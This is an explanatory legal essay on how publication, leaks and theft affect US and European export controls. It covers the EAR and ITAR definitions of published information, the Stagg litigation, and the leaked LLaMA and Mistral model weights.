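# Publication as an Irreversible Exit from Export Control

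## How export control works and how publication ends it

Export control laws restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to other countries. They cover information because a ban on shipping a machine tool achieves little if the maker can mail the drawings instead. In the United States and many other countries, export control stops applying to most unclassified information once somebody has made it public, and the rules provide no way to bring it back under control. A government that wants to keep such information from spreading has to act before publication or control something other than the information. Governments now face that choice over AI models whose weights (the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does) anyone may download, and over research whose results could help someone cause mass harm.

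The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and some military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the military items on the US Munitions List and the "technical data" needed to design, make or use them. The EAR don't cover anything the State Department controls exclusively, so anyone with a document to release first has to work out which department has jurisdiction over it. If this is unclear, the State Department issues a determination on request.

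Most cases under the EAR begin with the question of whether an item is "subject to the EAR". In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the phrase covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere in the world and some foreign-made items, less a list of exclusions. An item within this scope that appears on no control list is still subject to the EAR, under the residual label EAR99. BIS warns readers not to confuse the phrase with a licence requirement, which depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and for what use. So the holder of a technical report has to ask whether the report is subject to the EAR and, only if it is, whether this particular transfer needs a licence. A published report is normally not subject to the EAR, so its transfer does not require an EAR licence.

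### What counts as exporting information

Sending information out of the United States by any means, including email, is an export. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country is also an export, which the regulations call a "deemed export". A release can happen through conversation, an exchange of documents, or an inspection of equipment that reveals how it works. An engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled, unpublished process to a visiting Indian colleague has exported that process to India. For software, the deemed export rule covers human-readable source code but not the object code that machines run.

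The EAR and the ITAR treat nationality differently. Suppose the visitor was born an Iranian citizen and has since become French. Under the EAR, the release is an export to France, the visitor's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR (*Purpose and Definitions*, 22 CFR part 120), it is an export to every country where the visitor has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, which includes Iran. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the ITAR, so releases to them do not trigger the rule.

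Export control depends much more on who can read information than on where the file is located, as the rules on encryption show. Under both regimes, sending or storing an unclassified file abroad is not an export if the sender has secured it with end-to-end encryption that meets stated standards and, broadly, keeps it out of certain listed countries. Yet under the EAR, posting a file on an open website generally takes it out of export control, even though by that logic it should be the largest export possible, since it gives readers of every nationality access at once.

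### The five routes to "published"

The operative text is section 734.7(a) of title 15, which appears as *Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. Technology or software is "published", and therefore not subject to the EAR, when it is unclassified and someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Five routes follow, as examples and not as a closed list:

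1. subscriptions open to any individual who wants the information;
2. libraries and other public collections from which the public can obtain documents;
3. unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend;
4. public dissemination in any form, including a post on a website open to the public;
5. submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other representation of knowledge, with the intention that it will become public if accepted, to co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to the organisers of open conferences.

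Two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that are ready to make a gun, keep certain published material under control.

BIS has explained how it reads these words, mostly in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to exporters' questions. Copyright is not a restriction on dissemination, so a copyrighted book or journal article can count as published. (A report that circulates only under a confidentiality agreement would presumably fail the test, since the agreement is such a restriction.) A library that checks bags and controls its doors can still be open to the public. A doctoral thesis that exists at the university but is not readily available in its library is not published. An invitation-only conference can be "open" as long as all technically qualified people are eligible and attendees may take notes; if the organisers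 forbid notes altogether, it is closed.

The submission route is unusual because it applies before the public has seen anything. It depends on what the author intends when submitting the manuscript, so a paper that a foreign journal later rejects was still outside the EAR when it was sent to the reviewers.

Posting on the internet is the most important route in practice. The definition sets no minimum audience or time online, and the status of the information does not depend on government approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote the definition in a 2016 final rule, also titled *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. The rule records that one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the post brief, and that another warned of intentional abuse. BIS answered only by confirming that published technology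 and software are not subject to the EAR. The breadth is therefore deliberate, and someone deciding on a release can rely on it. BIS also noted that its wording was substantially the same as the definitions in the four multilateral arrangements through which exporting countries coordinate their controls (the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group). If the United States alone narrowed its definition, it would control information that the common wording leaves uncontrolled.

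### The ITAR's public domain

The ITAR reach a similar result. They can control information only if it is "technical data", and the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical data*, excludes whatever is in the "public domain", which here has nothing to do with expired copyright. The Code lists eight ways into the public domain, including bookstores, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries and patents. This list is narrower than the EAR's. A conference counts only if it takes place in the United States, public release "in any form" counts only after the responsible government department or agency has approved it, and no item mentions the internet. Someone who posts an unclassified missile drawing on a personal website without approval therefore cannot assume that the drawing has left the ITAR, whereas posting an ordinary EAR-controlled drawing there plainly fits the fourth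 route above.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Much academic work does not need to meet the definition of "published" to fall outside the EAR. Under a separate exclusion, technology or software that arises from fundamental research, and that the researchers intend to publish, is not subject to the EAR even before publication. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The idea comes from a 1985 national security directive, NSDD-189. The exclusion depends mainly on the freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a draft solely to protect patent rights or to catch its own confidential information, but the exclusion fails if the sponsor can withhold the results as trade secrets. It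 also covers only information, so in an example from BIS, a British and American university project on the Marburg virus may exchange methods and results without a licence but needs one to ship the virus samples. The EAR exclusion applies regardless of the kind of institution, whereas the ITAR version covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States.

Unpublished results can come under the EAR and leave it again. If researchers decide to withhold part of their results, that part becomes subject to the EAR, even if they do so voluntarily and only out of caution about security. Past transfers stay lawful, but future ones may need a licence. If the restriction later lapses, the results are no longer subject to the EAR. Once results are published, they stay outside the EAR permanently.

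### One report, before and after

Suppose a US company has an unclassified report on a manufacturing technique. The report is subject to the EAR, is not fundamental research, and needs a licence for every destination except Canada. On Monday it exists only on the company's servers. An employee needs a licence, or a licence exception that fits, to email it to a colleague in Vietnam or show it to a Vietnamese national in the same building. On Tuesday the company, which owns the report and is free to release it, posts it on its public website. (Whether the posting itself needs permission is a separate question.) From then on the report is not subject to the EAR, so the company, a competitor or a student who comes across it can send it to Vietnam without a licence under the EAR.

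On Wednesday the company regrets this and deletes the page, but the deletion does not restore control. The definition depends on whether the information "has been made available" to the public, and part 734 contains no procedure for returning published information to control, even if the owner requests it or BIS finds that the release was a mistake.

Publication frees a wide range of information from control, but only the information published, and only under those regulations. Know-how that the company left out of the report is still controlled, and so is any controlled equipment that the report describes. BIS also keeps jurisdiction over certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world that support nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. Under the ITAR, helping a foreign person to design or build a defense article is a "defense service", and the definition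 has no exception for help that draws on public sources. The Treasury Department administers sanctions under a separate body of law. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* accordingly cautions researchers that sending even public information to an embargoed country may need a licence.

### Legal and practical irreversibility

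The example combines two facts that a rule-maker has to keep separate. The report has legally left BIS's jurisdiction, and in practice nobody can collect the copies people have.

Publication is legally irreversible only under the current regulations, which BIS can amend. Section 734.7 had one paragraph of exceptions, for encryption, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). An amendment in January 2020 added an exception for gun files. That exception covered firearms under one export classification at the start of 2024 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), and has covered four since an amendment that April. The boundary of "published" has therefore changed before, and BIS could in principle add exceptions for other kinds of information, including information already online.

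Amending the regulations does not affect copies that people already have. A new rule could make it an offence to pass the file on, and because the EAR apply to US-origin items anywhere in the world, the rule might formally cover transfers between two foreign countries. In practice it would bind people the United States can find and prosecute. Someone abroad who downloaded the file last year can still use it without sending it to anyone.

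Practical irreversibility, unlike the legal kind, is also a matter of degree. It depends on how many people took copies, who they were, and whether they could use them. A report posted for an hour on a page nobody visits, like the obscure website that worried the commenter in 2016, may well meet the definition of "published". The law can't reverse that, yet deleting the page might recover the secret entirely. By contrast, the law still applies to the posted gun files, whatever has become of the copies. Anyone designing a rule should therefore ask how it would affect the number of usable copies held by the people who pose a concern. Whether the information remains subject to the EAR is much easier to settle, but that status alone may change very little.

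A government that takes this seriously has three options. It can require a licence to publish certain information, but in the United States that runs into the constitutional presumption against prior restraint, meaning government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before it occurs. It can ask authors to submit work to a government or expert body for voluntary review, with no legal duty to submit or to obey. The EAR already allow for this. Research that goes through voluntary government review keeps its exclusion if the authors release it consistently with the outcome, but anything they agree to withhold comes under control. Finally, the government can leave publication free and control what a reader would need next, as in the Marburg example, where exporting the virus requires a licence but exporting the paper does not.

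## Whether publishing needs a licence in the first place

Once the company in the earlier example had posted its report online, nobody needed an EAR licence to send it anywhere. But the report was still controlled at the moment of posting, and posting it made it available in every country, including those for which BIS might have refused a licence. If emailing the report to one colleague in Vietnam is an export, putting it on a page that anyone in Vietnam can read seems to be one too. The company might therefore have broken the law by posting it without a licence.

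### Publishing under the EAR

Under the EAR the company did nothing wrong, although the regulation alone leaves some doubt. *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers information that "has been made available to the public", which could mean only information that is already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) resolved this doubt in its 2016 answers to exporters, where it wrote that the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". An author had asked about sending a paper to a foreign publisher, in a field that needs a licence for every country except Canada. BIS replied that the author needed no licence, wherever the work had taken place.

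This guidance concerns a journal article, not a website, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based it on the general definition of "published", which treats a web post like any other form of publication. One commenter on the 2016 rule observed that the definition seemed to let someone free technology from control simply by releasing it, and BIS let the definition stand. In *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, the University of Nevada, Reno gives researchers the same reading, that a person may publish information covered by the EAR unless something else, such as a non-disclosure agreement, prevents it.

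So the company may publish the process without a licence, but it needs one to share the process privately with someone in Vietnam. A private email doesn't make the file public, so it is still an export even if the company plans to post the same file the next day. Allowing publication without a licence probably does little harm in ordinary commerce, since firms seldom give a valuable process away. But the rule offers no protection when the owner wants to publish, which is normal in academic science and with open-weight AI models.

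Section 734.7(a)(5), the submission route, protects the steps before publication. Without it, an author could publish freely but might need a licence to show the manuscript to a foreign referee or conference organiser. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the route to researchers conducting fundamental research. It did so to support what its officials saw as the governing principle of the whole area, that the intention to publish takes research outside the EAR.

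Federal funding does not create a licence requirement for publishing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a funded author may send a paper abroad "even if the release of the paper violates any agreements" with the government sponsor, though the author is still liable for the breach of contract. BIS is stricter about the fundamental research exclusion, which researchers lose for any results they communicate in breach of a required security review. An author who skips the review therefore seems able to submit the paper to a foreign journal without an EAR licence, but may need one to discuss the same results privately with a foreign colleague.

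Commercial teaching gets less protection. BIS thinks a company's course on its own machine tools is most likely subject to the EAR. The course might count as an open seminar if all interested and technically qualified people could attend and the fee reflected the cost of running the event, not of producing the data.

### The ITAR's approval wording

The ITAR have no general statement like the one BIS made about "the transaction in question". In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022), the seventh of the eight routes is public release in any form "after approval by the cognizant U.S. Government department or agency". The other routes lack those words, which allows two readings. Under the first, only the seventh route requires approval, so someone who gets an unclassified missile manual into a bookshop has put it in the public domain without needing permission. Under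 the second, the bookshop route only describes where public information is found, and putting technical data there for the first time is an export like any other.

The State Department takes the second view. Its proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would have required approval before anyone made technical data public. Approval could come from State, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, or a government contracting authority or other official with the power to allow release. State wrote that these requirements "are not new" and that the text only made an existing duty more explicit. A conference talk, journal article or web post could need authorisation, but the results of fundamental research, general principles taught in schools, and the contents of patents would not.

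The same proposal would have brought the ITAR closer to the EAR in other ways, by recognising public websites and by treating a manuscript sent to editors or conference organisers as already in the public domain. Authors would have needed permission to use these additional routes to publication.

The claim that the requirement was "not new" is open to doubt. The ITAR expressly made would-be publishers responsible for obtaining approval until 1984, when State dropped that wording. Export Law Blog also objected that State had given a very different account of "public domain" in *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an encryption developer challenged the export rules. BIS alone received thirty comments against the approval provision, although the provision was not part of BIS's rule. State never adopted it. In 2016 State revised its definition of "export" and left the remaining proposals for separate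 rulemakings. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), a reorganisation, moved the definition of "public domain" from section 120.11 to section 120.34 and kept the same eight routes. State's position therefore still rests on the general rule that exporting technical data requires a licence, not on an express rule about publishing.

### The Stagg case

Stagg, P.C., an export-control law firm, challenged that position in court. It wanted to use examples from books and libraries in conference talks and on its website. The examples would have been technical data if they had not already been public, and according to the firm the government had never authorised their release. The firm feared prosecution because of State's 2015 notice. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The firm argued that the licensing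 scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, chiefly because State may refuse a licence whenever it considers refusal "otherwise advisable", and applicants cannot seek review under the ordinary administrative statute.

At an early hearing before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the government's lawyers confirmed that they interpreted the existing rules as the firm had described. The State Department later softened this position with a notice on its website that nobody needed approval to republish material from printed books and journals.

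The firm began by asking for a preliminary order against any approval requirement for putting privately generated, unclassified information into the public domain. The order would have covered first publication. The district court refused because the order would have freed everyone who held unpublished technical data to publish it, which the court thought would seriously harm national security. The Second Circuit affirmed in 2016. This was the closest the case came to the question of first publication, but the courts ruled only on the preliminary order.

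In 2019 the district court again ruled against the firm, but it also rejected much of State's reading of the rules. It held that information in a bookshop or library is in the public domain even if nobody authorised its release. It rejected State's argument that material available only on the internet can never qualify, because a library may exist online. It agreed with State that the eight routes into the public domain are the only ones, that the internet as a whole is not a library, and that uploading controlled technical data to the open internet is an export. The court upheld the licensing rules under the First Amendment.

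In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, Judge Leval (2020) wrote on appeal that "Nowhere do the ITAR state or imply that prior government authorization is required" for public-domain status. The State Department's 2015 notice could not change an unambiguous regulation. Collecting public-domain material or changing its typeface does not bring it back under control, but changing its technical content does. Because the firm needed no licence for what it said it would do, its claim was moot. The court vacated the judgment and ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the licensing scheme is constitutional.

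Leval's sentence is too broad when read outside the opinion, because the seventh route does require approval. The firm's complaint concerned material "available from bookstores and libraries", and the court declined to consider material from the internet because the complaint had not mentioned any. *Stagg* therefore settles what someone may do with information already available in bookstores and libraries, but it does not establish that the holder of an unpublished missile drawing may publish it. Until the drawing is published, it is technical data, and in the view of both State and the district court, a release that reaches foreign readers is an export. The 2020 decision left the district court's judgment without binding force, so the point remains open, as does the constitutional one. A careful author would assume that first publication of ITAR technical data needs approval unless the fundamental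 research route applies.

### European rules on first publication

The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU dual-use regulation both exempt technology "in the public domain". Much like the EAR, they define this as technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. But neither definition covers material submitted for publication, and neither text has an equivalent of BIS's statement about the transaction that makes information public. Read literally, they exempt only information that is already public. EU law also treats making technology available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, so an author in the EU may need an authorisation for the upload itself. The Dutch government took that view in 2012, when it required a virologist to get an export licence before publishing an influenza paper.

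The EU regulation and the Wassenaar lists have a separate exemption for "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain knowledge of fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical aim. A paper on the physics of radar scattering might qualify, but one on how to build a better receiver might not. The US exclusion could cover both papers as long as the authors were free to publish.

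Under section 8 of the United Kingdom's *Export Control Act 2002*, the government may make a control order that prohibits or regulates three activities only if the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. The activities are communicating information in the ordinary course of scientific research, making information generally available to the public, and communicating information that is already generally available. By listing the last two separately, Parliament protected the first release of information as well as later copying.

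Section 8 gives limited protection, because it restricts the minister who writes the order but does not expressly give a defence to an exporter who breaks one. The Act also lets the Secretary of State decide whether a restriction is necessary, based on the circumstances when the order is made. An author relying on section 8 would presumably have to argue that the order itself was unlawful. The public-domain exemption does not clearly help either. An earlier order, the *Export of Goods, Transfer of Technology and Provision of Technical Assistance (Control)* (2003), defined "in the public domain" as "available without restriction upon further dissemination", copyright aside, and an unpublished manuscript is not yet available to anyone.

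### The checks in order

For a release from the United States, the order of the checks matters because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Is any of the information classified, or is it Restricted Data? The second term comes from the Atomic Energy Act and covers information about nuclear weapons and materials, which is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Publication does not lawfully release either kind. Unclassified nuclear technology may also fall under separate Energy Department rules.
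2. Has the author, or the author's institution, agreed to any limit on release? Grants, sponsorship agreements and non-disclosure agreements can all contain one. The limit binds as a contract and may also defeat the fundamental research exclusion.
3. Do the ITAR or the EAR apply? The routes differ, so, as Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* advises, whether a category of public information qualifies depends on which regulations govern it. If the ITAR apply and the work is not fundamental research, the author should obtain approval.
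4. If the EAR apply, is there a carve-out? Files ready to make a gun stay controlled after posting, and someone who publishes source code for non-standard encryption must email its web address to BIS and the National Security Agency.
5. Does the person releasing the information have the right to do so? The EAR definition does not address posting by someone other than the rightful owner, which the Bureau of Industry and Security leaves to other laws.

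The rules for publishing an unclassified university paper on radar, funded by a grant that doesn't limit publication, depend on the kind of radar. If it is civilian radar, the EAR apply, and the researchers can send the draft to a journal in Germany or present it at an open conference in Japan without a licence. If it is military radar on the Munitions List, they depend on the ITAR's provision for fundamental research at accredited US institutions. That provision fits awkwardly under a heading that requires information to be "published" already, but in its 2015 proposal the State Department accepted that such results need no authorisation before release.

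Suppose a defence contractor gave the authors unpublished measurements of a fielded system, and they include these in the paper. The measurements are not results of the university's research, and releasing them needs approval. Even sending the draft to the German journal could be an unlicensed export, because the ITAR was never amended to exempt journal submissions.

If the company's unpublished production process is dual-use and not for making something on the Munitions List, the EAR apply and no carve-out covers it. The company may post it after checking that nobody has classified it and that no customer or development partner requires the company to keep it secret. An engineer who works there may not make that choice alone, because the information belongs to the employer. If the process is for making a missile component that the ITAR cover, the company's ownership does not settle the matter,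 and it should seek approval.

A developer can apply the same checks to a trained AI model. The developer first looks for classified training data, and for promises made to data suppliers or to the owner of any model the new one was built on. A model built from technical data on weapons could fall under the ITAR, but an ordinary commercial language model would normally fall under the EAR. The definition of "published" has no exception for model weights, so a developer who owns the weights generally doesn't need a licence to post them for anyone to download.

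The terms of the download matter, however. If the developer admits only approved applicants and forbids them to pass the weights on, the weights are not available "without restrictions upon [their] further dissemination" and stay subject to the EAR. Weights released under terms that allow redistribution but ban certain uses probably do count as published, since the terms restrict use and not dissemination, though BIS's published answers discuss only copyright and property rights in the physical medium. Sharing weights before release is also harder to fit into the rules, because a developer that sends them to a foreign testing company a month early has not yet published anything. The rule on submissions lists datasets and algorithms but not weights, and it is written for work that somebody else will accept for publication. Unless another exclusion applies, the developer has to treat the transfer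 as an export and check whether it needs a licence.

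## What a leak does to controlled information

The releases discussed so far came from parties entitled to make them, such as a company that owns a report. Leaks and thefts can put the same information on the same kind of website without authorization. If a stolen file counts as "published", a thief can remove information from export control by posting it. If it doesn't, the file stays controlled even though anyone online can read it.

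### Two readings of the EAR

The definition of "published" in the Code of Federal Regulations covers unclassified information that "has been made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". On one reading, only public access matters, because the definition doesn't specify who must release the information and sets no condition about ownership or permission. BIS wrote an exception where it wanted posted files to stay controlled, as with files ready to make a gun.

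On the other reading, the definition covers only authorised releases. The phrase "without restrictions" best supports this reading. The owner of a stolen trade secret can still sue people who pass it on knowing where it came from, so the public arguably receives the information with a restriction. BIS has said that copyright and generic property rights in the physical medium are not such restrictions, but its 2016 rule and answers to exporters do not address trade secrets.

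A commenter on the 2016 rule noted that the definition of "published" seemed not to cover posting by anyone except the rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, and added that "such cases are addressed by other laws and regulations". This answer could support either side on whether leaked information stays controlled. BIS may have meant that the law of theft deals with the thief and the EAR have no further role, or that a leak falls outside the definition and the information is still controlled.

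The access reading seems more likely to be right, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reasoned from access elsewhere. In its 2016 answers, BIS explained that patents are outside the EAR because anyone can get the information from the public record, which makes it "impossible" to restrict access. It also let funded authors export papers in breach of their agreements with a sponsor, though those authors hold their papers lawfully.

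BIS treats technology "made public by the transaction in question" as outside the EAR. If that applies to thieves, this reading has the awkward result that a thief who posts a controlled file publicly may not violate the EAR, even though emailing it to a single buyer abroad would.

### The State Department's 2015 proposal

In June 2015, the Department of State proposed a rule under which military technical data made public without approval would have stayed out of the public domain, whether or not the government had paid for the work. Anyone, American or foreign, who exported or reposted the data would have violated the ITAR only if they knew that nobody had authorised the first release. If the government had told someone that a release was unauthorised, any further dissemination by that person would have been a violation.

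The original poster would have had no such protection. State considered posting technical data online a violation "even absent specific knowledge that a foreign national will read" it. Under the proposal, someone who disclosed the password to a server abroad could also have committed a separate violation for every controlled file on it.

The notice procedure would have protected innocent people, but each warning would also have confirmed to its recipient that the file was genuine and that the government cared about it.

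Commerce published a companion proposal the same day, without an approval requirement. Its Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the two departments would set out similar definitions in the same paragraph order so that readers could see where they differed. Paragraph (b) of State's definition of "public domain" contained the approval requirement, while paragraph (b) of Commerce's definition of "published" contained only the exception for encryption software. Since the drafters lined up the two texts so deliberately, it is hard to believe they thought the EAR already had an unwritten approval requirement.

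State received about 12,787 comments, according to the district court's January 2016 ruling in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. Senators Grassley and Johnson (2015) wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry that the scheme appeared to act as a prior restraint and might force people to seek permission before discussing firearms or 3D printing. A University of North Carolina law journal commentary, *Firearm "Gag Order" Bound to Miss its Mark*, objected to the clause that made internet posting an export.

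Clif Burns, in Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015), called the proposal a Catch-22 because it would exempt published information except when the government had not approved its publication. State had already faced the same complaint in the *Bernstein* case. Daniel Bernstein had asked a State official whether putting technical data in a library without approval could be an export violation, and the official said it could. When Bernstein relied on this in court, the government's lawyers called his reading "by far the most un-reasonable interpretation" of the rule.

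In its 2016 rule, the Department of State removed the clauses on internet posting and passwords and postponed the new definition of "public domain", but said that existing controls on internet posting would remain in place. According to its summary, the rule adds new sections on "unauthorized releases of controlled information". The amendments contain no such section, however, and do not change part 127, which lists violations.

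The proposal that State dropped included an express exemption for people who innocently pass on leaked data. Without it, they may be liable if leaked data is still technical data under the current rules, because civil penalties under the ITAR do not depend on knowledge. Stagg, P.C.'s *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2017) put those penalties at more than $500,000.

In 2019, the district court in the Stagg case held that information can enter the public domain through a library even without authorisation, but not through the open internet. It repeated one of these holdings in a later order, *Stagg P.C. v. US Department of State et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2019). Oddly, a leaked missile manual found only on a web forum would therefore still be controlled, but would leave control if a public library added a copy to its collection. Neither holding is binding now.

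### Classified information

Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. Unclassified information has no equivalent express rule for leaks. The EAR definition of "published" covers only unclassified information, so a leak can't bring classified information within it.

The White House applied this rule in December 2010, after WikiLeaks and newspapers had begun to publish US diplomatic cables. In a notice sent to agencies for their staff, the Office of Management and Budget said that classified documents remained classified even if they were already on public websites. It told federal employees and contractors not to open them on unclassified government systems.

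The notice was meant only to keep classified documents off unclassified systems, and it was addressed to people who had accepted special duties with their jobs, so it is less absurd than it looks. Export control applies to anyone who handles the information, including people who never accepted such duties. A similar rule for leaked export-controlled files would therefore be much harder to justify, unless it applied only to employees and contractors of the organisation that lost the files.

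### Who is liable after a leak

The leaker faces the greatest legal risk, however the export rules are read. Theft, computer-crime and trade-secret laws apply regardless of export control, and so do employment contracts. Sending the file to an accomplice abroad before it is public is an ordinary export. If the ITAR cover the file, both the State Department and the district court in *Stagg* regard uploading it as an export too.

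Under one reading of the EAR, the leak counts as publication, and the EAR no longer apply to someone who knowingly reposts the leaked file. Under the other, sending the file abroad may need a licence, and General Prohibition Ten also forbids people to buy, store, use or forward an item subject to the EAR when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with its export. This could apply even to a company that only keeps a copy.

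The press has the best constitutional argument. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally intercepted and recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, and a radio host later played the tape on air. Federal law prohibited anyone from disclosing a recording they had reason to know was illegally intercepted. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected the host because he had taken no part in the interception, had obtained the tape lawfully, and had broadcast something of public concern.

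*Bartnicki* was a suit for damages after a broadcast, and it did not involve national security. It therefore supports less than Stagg, P.C. claimed when it cited the case as an example of the Court refusing to let the government block publication in advance, even on national security grounds. The Court also declined to decide whether the same protection would extend to trade secrets. A newspaper could rely on *Bartnicki* to report that someone had stolen an AI model, or to quote documents showing that its developer had lied about its safety. It would have a weaker argument for hosting the model's weights, since readers can follow the story without them.

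A person who downloads a leaked file inside the United States and keeps it there does not normally export anything. The legal risk arises when they email it abroad, show it to a foreign colleague or build a product on it. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) warned exporters not to assume that the ITAR no longer controlled material just because it was on the internet. In doubtful cases, it suggested asking the State Department for a determination or the responsible agency for permission. A trade-secret owner may also have a claim against a downloader who knew, or should have known, that the file was stolen.

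### Fighter manuals and the LLaMA weights

*War Thunder* is an online combat game whose players argue on its forum about how accurately it models real vehicles. Since 2021, some have posted pages from military manuals to win these arguments, including material on the British Challenger 2 tank and the French Leclerc. In January 2023, players posted documents on the American F-16 and F-15E. Press reports described the documents as unclassified but export-controlled, and moderators removed the posts.

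In the State Department's view, the American pages were still technical data after they were posted, because no agency had approved the posting. A US player who saved them and sent them to a friend in Poland would have exported them. Not knowing that the pages were controlled would not have helped the player much. When commenters on the 2015 proposal complained that people might share technical data without realising it, the department replied in its 2016 rule that information is controlled only if it relates directly to a defense article or appears on the Munitions List. That reply is reasonable for a fighter manual with an export warning on its cover, but less so for a cropped diagram found in a forum thread.

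Continued control could still do some good in a case like this, because the game's publisher cooperated, the pages interested few people, and deletion may have left only a handful of copies.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later someone leaked the weights by posting a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but the files kept circulating, and within days hobbyists had the smallest model running on laptops. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

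Meta's terms limited redistribution, so the original weights had not been "published" before the leak. It made little practical difference whether the leak changed that, because the EAR had no classification specifically for model weights and exports to most destinations would not have needed a licence.

Leaks of larger models followed. In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral did not try very hard to recover it. That July the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 leaked about a day before Meta's planned release. None of these cases shows what happens when a government has specifically restricted the weights.

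### A theft of controlled weights

Suppose a US developer keeps a model closed and its weights fall under ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created this classification in January 2025 for the most heavily trained closed models, then said that May that it would not enforce it. Assume here that BIS does enforce it. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025) requires a licence to export such weights to any destination, in part because BIS feared that copies held abroad were easier to steal.

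On Monday a contractor in California copies the weights onto a drive. This is theft but not yet an export. On Tuesday the contractor sends them to an accomplice in Serbia, which is an unlicensed export on either reading of "published". On Wednesday the accomplice posts them with no conditions on their use, and by the weekend thousands of people have copies. ECCN 4E091 excludes published weights, but it uses the general definition of "published", so it doesn't settle whether the leaked weights count.

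| Who acts next | If the leak is a publication | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A US website offers the weights for download worldwide | No EAR licence needed | An unlicensed export, probably a knowing one |
| A researcher in Toronto sends them to a colleague in Brazil | No EAR licence needed | A re-export that needs a licence, if BIS ever learns of it |
| A US newspaper describes the model but does not host it | No EAR licence needed | Probably no licence needed, since the article does not contain the weights |
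| The developer sends its own copy to a data centre in Malaysia | No EAR licence needed | Licence needed |

The developer's position shows a problem with each answer. If the leak is a publication, the developer no longer needs a licence to export the stolen weights. That slightly weakens its incentive to guard them, though the prospect of losing exclusive use of a very expensive model is surely a much stronger incentive. If the leak is not a publication, the developer must apply for a licence to send the weights to Malaysia, even though its competitors there downloaded them on Thursday.

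Even on the access reading, the leak would release only the posted files from control. Training code that the contractor didn't take would still be controlled, as would a later version of the model. A company that privately fine-tuned the stolen weights would hold something new and unpublished, which might need its own classification. By analogy, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a modified design as a new item with its own technology.

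### Whether a leak should end control

The main argument for keeping leaked information under control is that lifting the controls would reward theft. Anyone able to steal a file, including an employee angry about a refused licence, could remove the restrictions on it by leaking it. Companies with no part in the theft could then openly build on the information.

If publishing stolen model weights freed them from export control, the added incentive to steal them would depend on the thief. A foreign intelligence service probably wants to keep the weights to itself, so it would gain little from the rule. Someone who leaks on principle wants other people to have copies, and achieves that whatever the file's legal status. Those who want to use the file openly, such as hosting platforms and commercial developers, would gain the most. Continued control would therefore do more to slow distribution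 after a leak than to prevent the leak.

One objection to controlling leaked information is that restricting what everyone already has is futile and punishes innocent people. Whether it is futile depends largely on timing. A rule that kept large US websites from hosting a leaked file might matter in the first hours, as the removal of the *War Thunder* pages probably did. Months after the LLaMA leak, such a rule would have achieved almost nothing except to put law-abiding users at a disadvantage. The concern about innocent people is easier to address, because a rule can apply only to those who know of the theft, as the State Department proposed in 2015. But this exemption would protect very few people after a famous theft, because almost everyone would know about it.

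Trade-secret law offers a compromise. In a 2004 case over leaked DVD decryption code, a California appeal court accepted that information posted online can remain secret if the posting is obscure or brief enough. But it refused to uphold an order against a man who had reposted the code, because by then the code had spread too widely to be secret. A similar export rule would restrict people who knowingly redistribute a leaked file until the file was in general circulation. Whoever stole the file would remain liable for any unlicensed export before then.

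The weakness of such a rule is that nobody could be sure what day control had ended. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by announcing the date or by setting a fixed period after a known theft. It would need to amend the EAR to do either, since the present definition doesn't distinguish between a file that ten people have and one that a million have.

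## Keeping files under control after they are posted: the 3D-printed gun rule

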